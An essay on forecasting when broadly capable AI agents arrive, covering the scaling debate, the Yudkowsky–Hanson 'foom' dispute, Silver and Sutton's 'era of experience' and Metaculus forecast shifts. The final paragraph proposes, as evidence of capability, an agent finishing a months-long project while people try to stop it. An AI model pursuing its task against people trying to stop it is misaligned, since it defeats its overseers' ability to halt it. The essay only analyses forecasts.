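Strategy adds the problem of slow feedback. A million attempts at a ten-second task take less than three hours when spread over 1,000 copies of a game, but a million attempts at a one-year business plan would take 1,000 years when spread over 1,000 real companies. Silver and Sutton think similar delays in science may naturally slow AI's self-improvement. A new drug, for example, needs trials that nobody can complete overnight, however good the AI that designed it.

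The arithmetic rules out learning strategy the way DreamerV3 learned Minecraft, but models may not need to learn it that way. People learn strategy without a million attempts, by reading, watching others and reasoning from a few experiences, and a general model has read more than anyone. If models already generalise well to new environments, a year-long project might be one more new environment, and the strategy delay could turn out short.

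Raw ability can also develop faster than judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often struggles to understand what its user wants. This is one reviewer's impression, but it fits the Civilization game in which a model ran its empire well but overlooked what mattered most.

### "The Game is Over!"

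When Gato was released in May 2022, Nando de Freitas, one of its creators, wrote in a widely quoted tweet: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the version Fortune (2025) reproduces, he added that the remaining work is to make such models bigger, safer and more efficient. His full list also included faster output, smarter memory, more kinds of data and "innovative data". On this view, how soon narrow skills come together depends mostly on engineering. No new theory of intelligence is needed first, and networks can learn to handle symbols without anyone building that ability in.

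Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, replied within days in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He called this position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" and argued that success at a few problems doesn't guarantee success at all of them. Systems of the time still made basic errors. The image generator DALL-E 2 often got the arrangement wrong when asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, and Marcus linked such failures to criticisms made in 1988. He thought no system was remotely close to understanding an arbitrary text or reasoning about an arbitrary problem, and that the remedy might be a fundamental rethink that borrowed from the study of human minds. He also quoted Murray Shanahan, a colleague of de Freitas at DeepMind, who saw very little in Gato to suggest that scale alone would bring human-level generalisation.

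Shanahan's comment was a fair reading of Gato, whose pretraining seemed to make it worse at an unseen Atari game. But de Freitas's claim has held up better as a forecast about AI in general. The leading models of late 2026 are still large neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data, and their scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months. However, the forecast would have been hard to get wrong, because de Freitas's list is broad enough to cover most of what developers have since done, including improving data and extending memory.

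Marcus made two claims, which have fared differently. The weaker one is that enlarging the networks won't be enough. Later in 2022, Marcus conceded that bigger models kept doing more impressive things, adding "So far." About three and a half years after the original dispute, he declared victory in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*. He was partly right, because developers did add reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools. Some of those tools are the kind of symbolic software Marcus favours, such as AlphaProof's proof checker or the JavaScript that the Gemini agents wrote in Minecraft.

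Models of the same general family now do much of what Marcus thought out of reach in 2022, so the stronger claim, that the errors showed a deep flaw only a rethink would fix, has held up poorly. The models are still unreliable in places, even on some questions that people find easy, but their failures are now very different from the earlier ones with red and blue cubes.

### Kokotajlo on XLand

A year before Gato, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had picked a different starting point, DeepMind's XLand agent. He called it the GPT-1 of goal-directed AI, meaning a proof of concept like the first and weakest of OpenAI's GPT models. He expected the equivalent of GPT-3 after two more papers and a few more tenfold increases in computing power.

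Capable agents arrived within about five years, but they came from language models that learned to act, not from XLand's successors. AdA, the next agent in the XLand series, was already starting to run out of new things to learn. Kokotajlo was right to take goal-directed agents seriously when many people thought of AI as something that classified pictures. The mechanism he pointed to, reinforcement learning across many tasks, is now part of how developers train language models, though he seems to have been wrong about which kind of system would benefit from it.

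### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson have disagreed since 2008 about "foom", the idea that one AI system could improve itself far beyond everything else within weeks or hours. Hanson accepts that an economy run by AI could grow much faster than today's, but he doubts that one small project could overtake the rest of the world.

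This stems from a disagreement about what broad ability consists of. Yudkowsky thinks it comes mostly from a few deep insights about how to build a mind. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports Hanson's view that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general. He thinks a system that performs well across the economy would need thousands of good components, each with its own details that are hard to get right. Industry likewise took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, though someone in the year 1000 who heard about its coming power might have imagined a blacksmith forging one terrible weapon.

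The difference matters for speed. Suppose AI has 100 skills to master, and mastering them all takes 100 units of work. If each skill takes one unit, AI has 80 skills after 80 units. If instead a general method takes 90 units to find, and each skill then takes a tenth of a unit, AI has no skills after 80 units, 50 after 95, and all 100 after 100. In the second case, a forecast extrapolated from the number of skills so far would be badly wrong right up to the end.

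AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero that played only Go, gave Hanson and Yudkowsky a concrete case to argue about. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) stressed that it became superhuman after three days of playing itself, without using centuries of human knowledge of the game, which on Hanson's view should have held it back. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing them, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky conceded that the program "clearly isn't a general AI", but argued that if progress had to be slow and piecemeal, computers should not have mastered Go this way.

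Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple and powerful tool, like the methods that sort lists or fit lines to data at superhuman speed. He thought one more such tool gave little evidence about whether tools of this kind will ever be enough. He estimated that, at past rates of progress, human-level ability across the economy might take centuries.

Hanson has the stronger case on Go. The result showed how fast a specialist can appear, and nothing in AlphaGo Zero's training shortened any of the three delays. But Yudkowsky's broader expectation that a fairly simple design could become broadly able has held up well. He later wrote that reality had gone further in his direction than he had argued, because simple systems had begun to generalise and improved quickly with more computing power. He added that this made large gains possible without self-improvement.

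*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written after GPT-4 came out, goes through their predictions one at a time and gives Hanson a slight lead. Yudkowsky had said that a mind about as clever as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, but progress has depended on enormous amounts of computing. He also expected improvements in one AI project to be of little use to others, but the whole field now uses variations on the same kind of network. A commenter on the review rated the two more evenly, crediting Yudkowsky on general designs and early arrival, and Hanson on computing power and the need for huge investment.

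Whether AI systems need human knowledge is still an open question. Self-play made it unnecessary in Go, but every leading general model starts from a vast amount of human writing, which looks much like Hanson's accumulated content. Hanson didn't foresee that one network could absorb so much of it in a single training run, and his estimate of centuries now looks much too long. His doubts that one project would leave everyone else behind have held up so far, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models scored within nine points of each other on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup.

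### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect superhuman agents soon but deny that imitating people can produce them. In what they call the "era of simulation", agents mastered Go, Atari and StarCraft but couldn't move from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. In the "era of human data", they say, agents gained breadth, but their abilities were limited because a network that copies people has trouble discovering what no person knows.

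In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (April 2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted that the next era of AI would combine the generality of models trained on human data with the ability of reinforcement learning agents to discover knowledge for themselves. Agents would learn from continuous streams of experience lasting months or years, and their rewards would come from measurable results in the world. A health assistant, for instance, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep instead of from an expert's opinion of its advice. Silver and Sutton called this transition imminent and presented it as an opportunity, but warned that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

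Part of the prediction came true quickly. Practice with automatic scoring is now a standard part of training, and SIMA 2 learned the game ASKA that way. The part about agents that keep learning for months has not come true yet. The Gemini agents in Minecraft ran for 27 hours and used notes and saved programs to remember what they had learned.

Both men have since left to build what they described. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver considers language models fundamentally limited by their dependence on human knowledge, and that some researchers at DeepMind still expect such models to achieve a lot. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's company is valued at $5 billion and aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Sutton's company, Oak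 Lab, has a similar aim. Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports Sutton's view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and his co-founder Khurram Javed also argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its understanding of the world.

If they are right, the strategy delay won't end until somebody solves continual learning. But notes and long contexts may be an adequate substitute, and the founders of a company that sells an alternative are not neutral judges of the existing approach.

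### How public forecasts moved

The dates only weakly support the claim, sometimes made, that Gato caused a collapse in forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a forum discussion about the forecasting site Metaculus, was under way by 12 April, a month before Gato. One participant pointed out that the same forecast had already moved 15 years in the opposite direction, from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 by October 2021. Several other impressive models also appeared in the spring of 2022, and nobody can separate Gato's effect from theirs.

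The forecasts kept moving earlier. The Decoder later reported a Metaculus forecast of January 2026 for a weak form of human-like AI, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. At one point, someone extended the trend since the start of 2022 in a straight line and got an arrival date of October 31, 2023.

Another participant in the 2022 discussion, Ryan Carey, warned that the forecasting question required one system to do four tasks that AI had almost mastered already, which would fall well short of automating all human work. The question is mostly about merging those skills into one system, so the predicted date can move decades earlier without any change in the strategy delay.

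Opinion swung again more recently. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as not ready and thought they needed another decade. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says he set out to explain why people had come to expect a longer wait, but the mood reversed as he finished his research. He still sees reasons why the wait could be long. He thinks one of the biggest unsettled questions is how far success at clean, well-defined tasks carries over to messy ones, such as running a real café with its staff, suppliers and paperwork.

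### Which results should change a forecast?

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a result should count. Let "fast" mean that a strategically capable agent with many superhuman skills arrives within five years, and "slow" that it takes longer. Then

new odds of fast = old odds × P(result if fast) / P(result if slow)

Suppose somebody starts at 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1. All the probabilities below are invented for illustration.

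| Result | P(result if fast) | P(result if slow) | Ratio | Chance of "fast" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert level at 100 trained tasks | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 53% |
| Success in a new environment much like the training ones | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Success in a new environment unlike any in training | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Failure in that unlike environment | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 33% |

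Success at trained tasks barely changes the forecast because it doesn't require any transfer, so we would expect an agent like Gato even if progress were slow. A network that only stores separate policies would usually fail at really unfamiliar tasks, so success at them is stronger evidence, and failure should lower the estimate.

A long list of trained skills can still mislead. Ten results like the one in the top row all have the same explanation, so after the first, the others add very little evidence. Treating them as independent would mean multiplying their ratios together, which gives about 3, or a probability of 75%, as if the agent had succeeded somewhere new.

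The ratio of 3 also depends on which delay one expects to be the longest. Someone who thinks models will soon cope with almost any new environment, but strategy will take decades, would expect such successes even in a slow world. If they put P(result if slow) at 0.50 instead of 0.20, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the estimate rises only to 55%. For that person, another unfamiliar game is weak evidence however well the agent plays it. Much stronger evidence would be an agent completing a project over several months while people tried to stop it.
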